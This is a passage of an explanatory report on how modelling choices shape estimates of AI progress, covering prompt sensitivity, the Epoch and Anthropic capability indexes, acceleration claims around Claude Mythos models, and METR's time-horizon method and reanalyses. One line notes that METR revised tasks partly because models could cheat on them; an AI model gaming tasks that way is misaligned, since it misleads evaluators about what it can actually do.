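The choice of prompt can reverse the direction of a capability curve. Zhang and colleagues tested four model families on 100 NeQA questions with three kinds of prompt. With the plain question, three of the four families got worse as model size increased, but all four got better when the prompt included worked examples with step-by-step reasoning. GPT-3's scores fell with the plain question, fell and then rose when the prompt added a hint, and rose throughout with the worked examples.

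Zhang and colleagues explain this by the size at which models start to take account of the negation, which is smaller with better prompts. The curve only falls if that size is beyond the largest model tested, and only rises if it is below the smallest. The sample was small, with a standard error of up to 5 points per score. The researchers also drew it from questions on which larger models did better in the original, non-negated form, which makes the fall more pronounced.

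The form of a hint also affects how accuracy rises. When van Adrichem and colleagues uncovered words scattered over a whole worked solution, accuracy climbed steadily, but when they revealed the solution from the beginning, accuracy changed little until most of it was visible.

Changing the format of a prompt can put a small model ahead of a large one. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) varied only the prompt format on a set of questions about images. Accuracy varied by 7.1 points for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and by 2.6 points for one with 32 billion, and under some formats the smaller model scored higher. Of two Gemma models, the larger varied more (5.9 points against 3.9), so larger models are not always steadier.

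Analysts can average scores over prompts or report only the best prompt's score, and the two can give very different curves. A model that scores 5% with each of nine prompts and 85% with a tenth has an average of 13%. The average is closer to what a user with an arbitrary wording would get, while the best score is closer to what the model can do. But the best of many prompts on a short test may have scored highest by luck, so the analyst should confirm the result on new questions.

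### How often individual tasks follow a trend

*Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) proposes a formula that relates a model's loss to its average performance over many tasks, and leaves predicting individual tasks to future work. Lourie and colleagues re-examined the study's 46 tasks one by one and found that only 39% improved smoothly and predictably, which shows that a formula can fit the average even when it doesn't fit most of the individual tasks.

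The 39% figure is the share of tasks that Lourie and colleagues called predictable, meaning that the scores lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. They put S-shaped curves in a separate "breakthrough" group because such curves are hard to extrapolate from their flat beginning. The figure therefore measures how often one simple kind of formula works in one set of experiments, not how many tasks lack jumps.

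The text used to measure the loss can also change how training datasets compare. On HellaSwag, a benchmark about completing descriptions of everyday situations, models trained on two collections of web text followed the same curve when Lourie and colleagues measured loss on web text. When they measured it on computer code, one collection seemed much better. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the choice of text reversed which collection looked better. A related problem, identified in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, is that averaging the loss over tokens discards information that could help predict the score.

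The range of models tested can also affect whether a trend appears. On the yes-or-no benchmark BoolQ, one research group's models showed no trend because their losses were too similar. Another group's models, which covered a wider range, did show one.

Krajewski and colleagues succeeded with all twelve of their benchmarks, which is compatible with these results because they controlled the set-up tightly and fitted only runs clearly above chance. But a few clean curves are weak evidence about tasks in general. If someone picked five of the 46 tasks at random, there would be a less than 1% chance that all five were predictable and about a 7% chance that none were.

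## How breakpoints and benchmark selection shape claims that progress has accelerated

Wu and Lo broke a benchmark's average down by easy and hard questions. Researchers who ask whether AI progress has sped up instead merge many benchmarks into one score, because no single benchmark covers enough years. Early models score near zero on hard benchmarks, and recent models score near 100% on easy ones.

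### From many benchmarks to one score

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, merges benchmarks with item response theory, a method for scoring exams in which not everyone sits the same paper. It places the ability of test takers and the difficulty of test items on one scale. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses this form for an index of mathematical ability:

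chance that model i answers question j correctly = σ(a_j · (θ_i − b_j))

Here θ_i is the model's ability, b_j is the question's difficulty, a_j is how sharply success depends on ability, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The ECI applies the same idea to whole benchmarks instead of individual questions.

Suppose an old model has taken only an easy benchmark and a new model only a hard one, and each scored 50%. A third model scored 88% on the easy benchmark and 12% on the hard one. If a = 1 for both benchmarks, the third model's ability is 2 units above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 2 units below the hard one's. The new model is therefore 4 units better than the old one, although they never took the same test. But this comparison depends entirely on the third model's scores. If it had scored 18% on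 the hard benchmark, the gap would be only 3.5 units.

Scores close to 100% give poor estimates of ability. With a = 1, going from 50% to 51% raises the estimate by 0.04 units, while going from 98% to 99% raises it by 0.70. One mislabelled question can therefore greatly change the estimate for a model that has nearly solved a benchmark.

The formula also doesn't fix the scale. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction, so the analyst has to choose a zero and a unit. Epoch AI rescales its maths index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150, which makes the index comparable with the ECI. The choice of anchors doesn't affect the ratio of two slopes, but a curved rescaling does. Suppose a developer's best model scores 130, 140 and 150 in successive years, which is steady progress. If the analyst replaces each score with e^(score/10) and adjusts the formula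 to match, every predicted benchmark result stays the same, but the second year's gain becomes 2.7 times the first year's.

Any claim of acceleration depends on the scale used to measure progress. Epoch AI uses a logarithmic scale for the time horizon, so doublings at regular intervals count as steady progress.

### A line in two pieces

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave only to selected partners, largely because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model (a system card is a developer's report on a model's tests and risks) introduces a measure of acceleration. It uses Anthropic's own version of the index, the AECI, and works as follows:

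1. Fit item response theory to about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal to Anthropic. Treat different settings of a model, such as with and without written reasoning, as separate models.
2. For each Anthropic model, keep only the setting with the highest score.
3. Drop every model that did not beat all the earlier ones. The rest form the frontier.
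4. Choose a breakpoint, fit one straight line to the frontier before it and another after it, and divide the later slope by the earlier one.

Anthropic calculated the slope ratio once with the breakpoint at each of the three frontier models before Mythos Preview. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the card, gives the slopes for two of the breakpoints, and *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, gives them for the third.

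| Breakpoint | Earlier slope (points a year) | Later slope (points a year) | Slope ratio | Frontier models from the breakpoint on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 | 4 |
| Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 | 3 |
| Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.29 | 2 |

Moving the breakpoint hardly changes the earlier slope, so nearly all the variation comes from the later slope. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic says only that the number of frontier models is small. When it refitted the line nine days later for the release of Claude Opus 4.7, it counted eight models up to Opus 4.6, which makes nine with Mythos Preview.

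### Two models, two months apart

With the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, the later line depends on two models, released on 5 February and 7 April 2026. A line can pass exactly through any two points, so the fit gives no sign of how reliable its slope is.

The slope is also very sensitive to the release date. If two models are released t days apart, delaying the second by d days without changing its score multiplies the slope by t/(t + d). Here t is 61, so a 30-day delay would have lowered the slope ratio from 4.29 to 2.88, and a release 30 days earlier would have raised it to 8.44. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.5, the later segment covers 134 days, and the same delay would lower that ratio only from 1.86 to about 1.5.

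Release dates depend on safety reviews and business decisions as well as on research. Anthropic's staff could use an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, 19 days after the release of Opus 4.6. An analyst could reasonably plot models by the date of first internal use instead, and the slope between these two models would change if the time from first internal use to release differed between them.

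The largest ratio may also depend on how the two lines join. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates from Anthropic's graph that Opus 4.6 scored about 153 and Mythos Preview about 161. A gain of 8 points in 61 days is 48 points a year, which gives a slope ratio of 3.0. The published slope of 67.4 points a year would require a gain of 11 points in the same period. The estimates may be slightly off, or the later line may start from the end of the earlier line rather than from Opus 4.6's score.

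All three ratios are still well above 1, and Mythos Preview scored higher than the old line predicted, so the bend remains. But ratios of 1.86 and 4.29 lead to very different forecasts, and the higher one is mostly due to the short time between two releases.

### Error bars and the choice of benchmarks

Anthropic calculated the error bars on each model's score by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and taking the range that contained 95% of the results. The bars for Mythos Preview are "quite large", according to the card. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for the model, so few could measure its ability.

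Even so, the bars are probably too narrow. Any two of these subsamples share most of their benchmarks, so the results vary less than they would with fresh sets of benchmarks. For a plain average over n benchmarks with variance s², the average of a random 80% has a variance of (1/(0.8n) − 1/n)·s², or 0.25·s²/n, around the full average. That is a quarter of the usual sampling variance, so the bars are about half as wide as an ordinary confidence interval. An ability estimate is not a plain average, but roughly the same should hold for it.

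If Mythos Preview's score were 3 points too high, the slope over the two months from Opus 4.6 would be 18 points a year too high, more than the entire earlier slope.

Anthropic names benchmark selection as its greatest uncertainty. The index assumes that one number describes a model's ability, but a new model may have improved more at some things than at others. Suppose a model is 10 points better than its predecessor on coding benchmarks and 2 points better on the rest. An analyst could defend an index in which coding makes up three-quarters, half or a quarter of the benchmarks, and the overall gain would then be 8, 6 or 4 points, respectively. Over 61 days, these gains give slopes 3.0, 2.3 and 1.5 times the earlier slope of 15.7 points per year.

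Anthropic used the capability benchmarks it regularly tracks, and acknowledges that this is itself a selection. Random subsamples cannot correct for it, because if the full list has too much coding, an 80% sample will too. The link between internal and public results is also weak because it depends on a small number of shared models and tests, so AECI scores are not comparable with public ECI scores.

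The company also ran two robustness checks. The first was a set of ablations, which recalculated the slope ratio after removing families of benchmarks and groups of models. The second was a walk-forward analysis, which refitted the whole index at each past release date, using only the data available at the time, to test whether new models always look like a break in the trend when they first come out. If they do, Mythos Preview's departure from the trend would mean little.

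But the card gives no figures from either check, and its two descriptions of them are hard to reconcile. Anthropic first writes that the ablations confirmed the "relative stability" of the slope ratio, and later that the size of the bend "varies significantly" with changes to the data and method. Both could be true if the ratio varied a lot but always stayed above 1, which readers cannot check without the numbers.

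### A step or a steeper slope

A score above the old line can mean a one-off step, after which progress continues at the old rate, or a lasting increase in the rate. Two months of data cannot separate them. If the old rate is s points a year and a step adds c points, the slope from just before the step to t years later is s + c/t, so the slope ratio is

1 + c/(s·t)

When Anthropic refitted the line for Opus 4.7, the old rate was 13.6 points a year and Mythos Preview stood 5.8 points above the line. If this was a one-time jump and progress then continued at the old rate, the ratio of the rate measured since the jump to the old rate would be 3.6 after two months, 1.9 after six months, 1.4 after a year and 1.2 after two years. If the underlying rate had changed, the ratio would not keep falling towards 1.

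Opus 4.7 was only 1.0 point above the old trend line, within the error bars. It didn't change the slope ratio, because it scored lower than Mythos Preview and so didn't count as a frontier model. Excluding such models makes sense for tracking the best model available, but it means a weaker successor can never lower the slope. Assuming Opus 4.6 was exactly on the old line, the slope ratio from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview is 3.6, and including Opus 4.7 lowers it to 2.2.

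The apparent conflict between accounts of the next frontier model, Mythos 5, starts in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The summary and conclusion place the model on the expected trend, while the AECI section places it above the old trend line, by about as much as Mythos Preview. These statements refer to different lines. Mythos 5 is above the old line but on a parallel one that starts at Mythos Preview's higher level, as it would be after a one-time jump.

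The scores support this reading, though each has a wide interval. Anthropic refits the index for every card, so scores from different cards are not directly comparable.

| Model | Card | AECI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (highest-scoring version) | June 2026 | 158.91 | 156.19–162.84 |
| Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 161.29 | 157.32–165.39 |
| Mythos 5 | September 2026 | 159.46 | 156.30–165.46 |
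| Opus 5 | September 2026 | 160.73 | 157.35–167.11 |
| Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | 161.98 | 158.20–169.00 |

The June scores rise by 2.4 points in the 63 days from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5, or 14 points a year, which is about the old rate. The September scores rise by 2.5 points in the 84 days from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1, or 11 points a year. At twice the old rate, the second gain would have been about 6 or 7 points. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 concludes that the jump was a "one-time event" that moved the whole line upwards. This is a fair reading of the scores, but it could easily be wrong because the intervals are 9 to 11 points wide.

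Between June and September, the refit alone lowered Mythos 5's score by 1.8 points, three-quarters of its June lead over Mythos Preview. Differences this small also determine which models count as frontier models. When Anthropic released Opus 5, it described the model as no more capable overall than Fable 5, which has the same weights as Mythos 5. But in the September scores, Opus 5 is ahead of Mythos 5 by 1.3 points, so Opus 5 counts as a frontier model. Opus 5 also lies above the old line, unlike Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, so the higher level is no longer confined to the Mythos models.

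### Which models to count

Two months later METR, an outside organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reached a different conclusion. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and saw data on unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analysis choices give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. The ratio is 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

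METR's breakpoint leaves a year of data after it, so its estimate depends much less on any one release date than the 4.29 estimate does. But a longer segment does not distinguish a one-time jump from faster steady growth. If models are evenly spread over that year and a jump of 5.8 points comes halfway through, as Mythos Preview did, a least-squares line rises about 1.6 times as fast as the old rate of 13.6 points a year, even if the underlying rate has not changed. That ratio is within METR's confidence interval.

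The evidence for a steeper slope comes mainly from unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that a single jump at Mythos Preview, with no other change of pace, could fit the public models alone, but that the internal models rule it out. Including the internal models raised the estimate to about 1.9, from about 1.7 in a recent Anthropic card for a smaller model. Outsiders cannot repeat this analysis. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

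Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the speed-up may not extend to messier work. The dispute continued with the next model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) came out four days after METR's assessment. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) rejects the company's decision that the model does not cross its threshold for accelerated AI research.

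### Eight curves on four measures

In the April study that contains the formula for the maths index, Epoch AI tested for acceleration without choosing a single breakpoint in advance. It used four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, the maths index, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems.

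Epoch AI prepared the data for each measure in four ways:

- Records only: each model that beat all earlier ones, as in Anthropic's method.
- Named releases: the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record.
- Daily maximum: the best score available on each day, which stays flat between records.
- Daily interpolation: a straight line from each record to the next, with one value for each day.

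The daily versions address the uneven timing of releases. If developers release two record-setting models one year and ten the next, a curve fitted to releases gives the second year five times as many data points. Epoch AI notes that more frequent releases can look like faster progress, and that interpolation avoids this.

It then fitted eight curves to each dataset. The simplest was one straight line. Another had separate straight lines for reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before they answer) and for all other models. A third was a line with at most one breakpoint, whose position the software chose. The other five bend upwards: a line with a logarithmic term, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential and a hyperbola. The hyperbola, y = a + b/(t₀ − t), rises to infinity at the date t₀.

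A flexible curve fits known data at least as well as any simpler curve that is a special case of it, so Epoch AI compared the curves by their forecasts. It fitted each curve to the data up to some date, measured the curve's forecast errors on later models, then added one observation and repeated this. It chose a forecast distance of six months for the main test beforehand, and also calculated errors for the next observation alone and for distances of three, nine and twelve months.

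On the ECI, the time horizon and the maths index, data from 2023 onwards showed strong evidence of acceleration compared with a single straight line. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models fitted best overall, with reasoning models starting at a higher level and then improving roughly two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, a single straight line fitted best.

Epoch AI suggests that WeirdML shows no acceleration because it gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers have not focused on training models for that setting. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real acceleration could have gone undetected. The other three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can easily train models to do well. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence of acceleration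 than three independent results would be.

Epoch AI dates this acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, and it is also different from the one in the Mythos Preview card. METR's baseline runs from March 2024 to October 2025, mostly after reasoning models arrived. Progress in 2026 could be twice as fast as that baseline and a larger multiple of the pace in 2023.

### What held up across the choices

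Epoch AI reached the same main conclusions with all four ways of preparing the data, but the shape of the acceleration was not robust. For each measure, several upward-bending curves forecast about as well as the best one, so the data do not determine a growth rate. These curves may nearly match over the past two years and still give completely different forecasts for the next five, since one of them reaches infinity and another is a straight line.

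Epoch AI identified the curves that were close to the best by leaving out one observation at a time, or one-tenth of the days at a time for the daily data. It included a curve in the set of best-performing fits if that curve did better than the overall best one in at least 5% of these trials. Epoch AI calls this technique approximate, not a formal statistical test.

Holding back later data does not remove all hindsight from the ECI test, because the researchers chose the eight curves in 2026, when they already knew what had happened. The test's first forecasts use data up to June 2024, but OpenAI released the first reasoning model that September, so nobody could have fitted a separate line for reasoning models in June.

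The study is still close to a multiverse analysis. Epoch AI calculated errors in two ways for each of the two release datasets and in one way for each of the two daily datasets, which makes six versions of each measure. With four measures and eight curves, that gives 192 results at the six-month distance alone. The study also reports sets of curves that performed well, where many studies would report only the best one.

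But every version of a measure uses the same mix of benchmarks, the choice that worries Anthropic most. Dropping a model from the data shows how much the result depends on that release, but not how much it depends on any one benchmark. Anthropic varied the benchmarks but fitted a two-piece line each time. Nobody has yet published results that combine different selections of benchmarks with different curves, breakpoints and rules for including models.

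## How modelling choices move METR's time horizons

METR publishes the data and code behind its time horizons, so other analysts can rerun the calculation with different choices. Those choices can roughly halve or double a single model's horizon. Most of them change the doubling time much less, but the choice of which tasks and years to include changes it substantially.

### From timed tasks to a trend line

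METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the calculation, which has five steps:

1. Pay professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task, and take the geometric mean of the successful times. If there is no reliable time, use an estimate.
2. Have the AI model attempt each task several times, usually six or eight, and score every attempt as a pass or a fail.
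3. Fit a curve that gives the model's chance of success for each task length.
4. Read off the lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%. These are the model's 50% and 80% horizons.
5. Plot the logarithm of the horizon against the release date for the leading models and fit a straight line.

The curve in step 3 is logistic:

chance of success = σ(β · (ln h − ln t))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's 50% horizon, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the same function as in item response theory. METR chooses h and β separately for each model, to maximise

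sum over tasks of w · (S · ln p + (1 − S) · ln(1 − p))

where p is the predicted chance of success and S is the share of attempts that succeeded. The weight w is one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in the same family, so that a large group of similar tasks does not dominate.

Solving the curve for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

p-horizon = h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The time horizon is h at 50% success and h · (1/4)^(1/β) at 80%. Suppose h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, which is about what METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 imply. The 80% horizon is then 71 minutes. With the same h and a β of 1, it would be 3 hours.

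The line in step 5 is log₂ h = a + b · date, and the doubling time is 1/b. No other step uses release dates. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) therefore call the exponential growth entirely empirical, and they do not dispute the growth.

### Why the 80% horizon is less certain

The 80% horizon comes from the same two-parameter curve as the 50% horizon, h. The curve cannot fit short and long tasks independently, so better results on long tasks can lower the 80% horizon. If h rises from 4 to 8 hours between one model and the next while β falls from 1 to 0.6, the 80% horizon drops from 60 to 48 minutes. METR acknowledged this problem in a January 2026 note on the method's limitations and described the 80% figure as something of an afterthought.

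Horizons at higher success rates cannot currently be measured. With h at 12 hours and β at 0.6, the formula gives a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds, but that number comes almost entirely from the assumed shape of the curve. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty.

### METR's sensitivity study

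In March 2026 METR published a study of how much its results depend on modelling choices. It had just corrected a mistake in its software, which had penalised steep curves and so made every curve slightly too shallow. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

Very short tasks can distort the curve too. A logistic curve predicts that a strong model will almost never fail them, but models occasionally do. A failure lowers the log-likelihood by 6.9 if the curve predicted a 99.9% chance of success, but by only 3.0 if it predicted 95%. A few such failures therefore make the fitted curve shallower, which moves the 80% point towards shorter tasks and the 50% point towards longer ones. No task in the suite is longer than 30 hours, so there is little data at the other end to constrain the curve.

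In a demonstration, METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes. Although this could only improve the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than 2 hours.

METR also tried eleven other ways to fit the curve, including versions with a built-in failure rate on easy tasks and methods that assume no particular formula. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

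To compare the methods, METR left out one family of tasks at a time and predicted the results on that family. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model did best. Nguyen and Fithian later found that this common-slope curve beat METR's original version on 11 of 12 measures of prediction error, which gives analysts a reason to prefer it. METR's figures imply that the common slope puts Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 8 hours 20 minutes.

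Removing the public tasks changed the result even more. About 15% of the suite is public, and a developer could in principle have trained on those tasks. On the private tasks alone, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon is 7 hours 11 minutes instead of 11 hours 59 minutes, while most other models' horizons change by only 5–10%. Nearly all the difference comes from a handful of machine-learning research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects the drop simply shows how much a few tasks can matter.

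### Errors in the human times

The calculation treats each task's length as exact, but METR estimates from tasks that several people completed that 80% of individual times are within a factor of about 3 of the true length. The factor is 4 for lengths that staff or experts only estimated.

When task lengths are estimated with noise, the longest estimates are more likely to be too high than too low, which probably inflates the horizons of the strongest models. Capping task lengths at 8 hours lowers recent models' 50% horizons by 10–15%. METR also used a method called SIMEX, which adds more noise to the task lengths, measures the effect and extrapolates back to zero noise. If doubling the variance of the noise multiplies the horizon by e^b, the noise-free horizon should be the measured one times e^(−b). This gives Opus 4.6 a corrected horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes. METR stresses that the correction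 is uncertain, and it cannot rule out any reduction from 0 to 60%.

The next table converts changes to Opus 4.6's 50% horizon into months of progress, assuming that horizons double every four months.

| Analysis | 50% horizon | Months of progress lost |
|---|---|---|
| METR's standard curve, all tasks | 11 h 59 min | 0 |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as passed | about 9 h | 1.7 |
| Same slope for every model | about 8 h 20 min | 2.1 |
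| Noise correction | 7 h 38 min | 2.6 |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | 3.0 |
| Private tasks, noise correction and a built-in failure rate | 5 h 9 min | 4.9 |

METR writes that reasonable modelling choices generally keep the estimate within its confidence interval. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. The estimate in the last row of the table is just below that range because it combines three choices that all lower it.

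Other choices raise the time horizon. METR ignores people who tried a task and failed, although a failure after several hours suggests that the task is long. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) took the failed attempts into account, which raised the models' horizons by 28–47%. According to METR's January note, using the arithmetic mean of the human times instead of the geometric mean would make them about 25% longer on average.

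### Why METR worries more about the tasks

METR considers task selection a bigger source of uncertainty than any analytical choice. The suite has only about 230 tasks, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours, and METR's confidence intervals often extend a factor of two in both directions. METR calculates these intervals with a bootstrap, repeatedly drawing task families, tasks and attempts at random from the existing data and refitting the curve each time.

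The bootstrap shows how much the result would vary with other tasks of the same sort, but it doesn't cover different sorts of task. When METR applied the method to tasks in which a model operates a computer by sight, it found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter, a gap of about two years at a four-month doubling time. None of the curves METR tried changes the horizons nearly as much.

### Level and trend

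A 35% cut in the 50% horizon is equivalent to only about two and a half months of progress at a four-month doubling time, because it reverses 0.62 of a doubling (log₂(1/0.65) ≈ 0.62).

Cutting every model's horizon by the same percentage would lower the trend line but leave the doubling time unchanged. Cutting only the newest models' horizons also makes the line less steep. Suppose seven models come out four months apart, each with twice the horizon of the one before. Lowering only the last model's horizon by 35% raises the fitted doubling time from 4.0 to 4.3 months. This matters because several corrections in METR's study mainly affect the strongest models.

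ErnestScribbler also found the trend more stable than the level of the horizons. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons* replaces the logistic curve with isotonic regression, which assumes only that success never rises with task length. It still finds a doubling time of roughly four months, and 111–121 days for the 80% horizon.

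All these reanalyses use METR's tasks and human completion times, so they cannot rule out an error that grows with task length. If METR's stronger professionals tended to take on the harder tasks, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short and progress would look slower than it is. ErnestScribbler could not test this with the public data. METR notes that most of its longest tasks have only estimated times, and that a consistent error in those estimates could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

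### A new set of tasks

In January 2026 METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks. It added 73, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because instructions were confusing, scoring was faulty or models could cheat. The number of tasks of 8 hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had human completion times for only 5 of them.

The new tasks made the trend steeper. The horizons of two 2023 versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. METR also switched testing software, but found that this explained only a small part of the change. The table shows the doubling time of the 50% horizon, with 95% confidence intervals where METR gives them.

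| Models included | Old suite | New suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Going from 165 to 131 days means 26% more doublings per year. The new figure is inside the old confidence interval, but that interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites share most of theirs, so the agreement is less reassuring than it seems. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, so the two trends measure slightly different things. The comparison is also imperfect because METR retested only 14 of its 33 models and, for the row since 2019, had to reuse the old results for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

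The start date affects the estimated doubling time more than the task suite does. With the new suite, the doubling time falls from 196 to 89 days as the start date moves from 2019 to 2024. The old suite had already given a doubling time of 110 days for models since 2024, which is equivalent to tenfold growth a year. *METR time horizons now 10x year* nevertheless presents the new suite as evidence that progress is much faster than earlier estimates, at about tenfold a year compared with threefold before 2024.

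The later start is defensible because Epoch AI's acceleration study, which uses these horizons as one of its measures, found that the pace of progress changed when reasoning models arrived that year. But starting later leaves fewer models for estimating the slope.

### Four curves that fit equally well

METR's straight line assumes that the doubling time is constant. An analyst tested this assumption with a Bayesian reanalysis of the new suite's data, up to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Bayesian methods combine data with prior assumptions about what is plausible. The analyst used item response theory, tied each task's difficulty to how long it takes humans, and tried four curves for the models' ability over time: a straight line (which means exponential growth in the horizon), a quadratic, a power law, and a curve that levels off.

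All four curves fitted the data equally well, each with a Brier score of 0.067, and their estimates of past horizons agreed, but their forecasts differed widely. Under the curve that levels off, the horizon almost never reaches one month of human work, whereas under the other three it eventually reaches any length. Because the data give little reason to prefer one curve, the forecast depends mostly on which path the analyst considered plausible beforehand.

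A METR researcher replied that data going back to 2019 would probably favour the straight line or a power law that bends slightly upwards. The analyst then added the older models and found that the four paths still fitted about equally well, although no single smooth curve closely follows a bend in the early results. METR's test, on models from 2019 to March 2025, clearly favoured exponential growth, but it compared this with linear growth and growth that shoots up to infinity, not with growth that slows gradually.

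### The dispute over the 80% figures

The analyst also asked what an 80% horizon means, because tasks of the same length vary greatly in how hard they are for AI. The analyst estimated that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long. In METR's data, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always fails on another third and has mixed results on the rest.

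A "typical" 80% horizon is the task length at which a model has an 80% chance of success on a task of average difficulty, while a "marginal" 80% horizon is based on a task picked at random. If at some length a model succeeds on 98% of the easiest third of tasks, 80% of the middle third and 25% of the hardest third, that length is its typical 80% horizon, even though its average success rate there is only 68%. At 50%, easy and hard tasks balance out in the analyst's statistical model, so the two definitions agree.

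At an 80% success rate, the typical and marginal horizons differed by roughly a factor of ten or more. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the typical horizon was 21 minutes and the marginal one 0.8 minutes, while METR had reported about 15 minutes. The analyst argued that METR's figure was close to the typical horizon and that the marginal one was more relevant in practice.

METR staff agreed that the marginal horizon is the right one, but said METR's method is already closer to it. METR fits each curve to all attempts on all tasks, so the hard tasks at each length lower the curve. The analyst accepted that the description of METR's method had been wrong.

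A statistician who works with METR had built a separate Bayesian model, also using the marginal definition, and its 80% horizons for recent leading models were about twice METR's published ones. The results probably differ because the reanalysis treated estimated task lengths like measured ones. Errors in the estimates then look like real differences in difficulty, which shortens the marginal horizon. Nobody in the exchange tested this explanation by refitting the reanalysis without the tasks whose lengths were estimated.

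Even a tenfold difference in level has a limited effect on a forecast. The analyst estimated when the 80% horizon would reach 125 years of human work, giving equal weight to the quadratic and the power law. The average date was June 2030 with the typical definition and April 2031 with the marginal one.

### Equal steps that are not equally hard

On METR's plot, the step from 3 to 30 minutes is as large as the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian tested whether the two steps are equally hard, using results from 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks. They replaced the straight-line relationship between a task's difficulty and the logarithm of the time humans take to complete it with a flexible curve that can only rise. The curve was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere, so the first step is much easier than the second.

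A flat stretch like this can turn steady progress into a jump. Suppose each doubling of task length adds one unit of difficulty, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where each doubling adds only 0.2 units. A series of models that gains one unit of ability every four months would cross that stretch, almost four doublings, in about three months instead of nearly 16.

METR's logistic curve has no flat stretch, so it smooths this jump away. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted the models' abilities directly, on a suitable scale, the result was almost identical to the time horizons from the logistic curve with a common slope. They suggest that METR's method may in effect measure general ability more than the length of task a model can do half the time.

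On all 12 measures, their curves predicted results on held-out tasks better than the common-slope logistic did. Much of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for some of these the new estimate was outside METR's original 95% interval. The flat stretch is therefore well supported, but it concerns older models. For current models, the existing data cannot show whether longer tasks contain another flat stretch or an unusually steep one.

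### The November 2026 report

By May 2026 the strongest models were too capable for the task suite to measure well. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its plot, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

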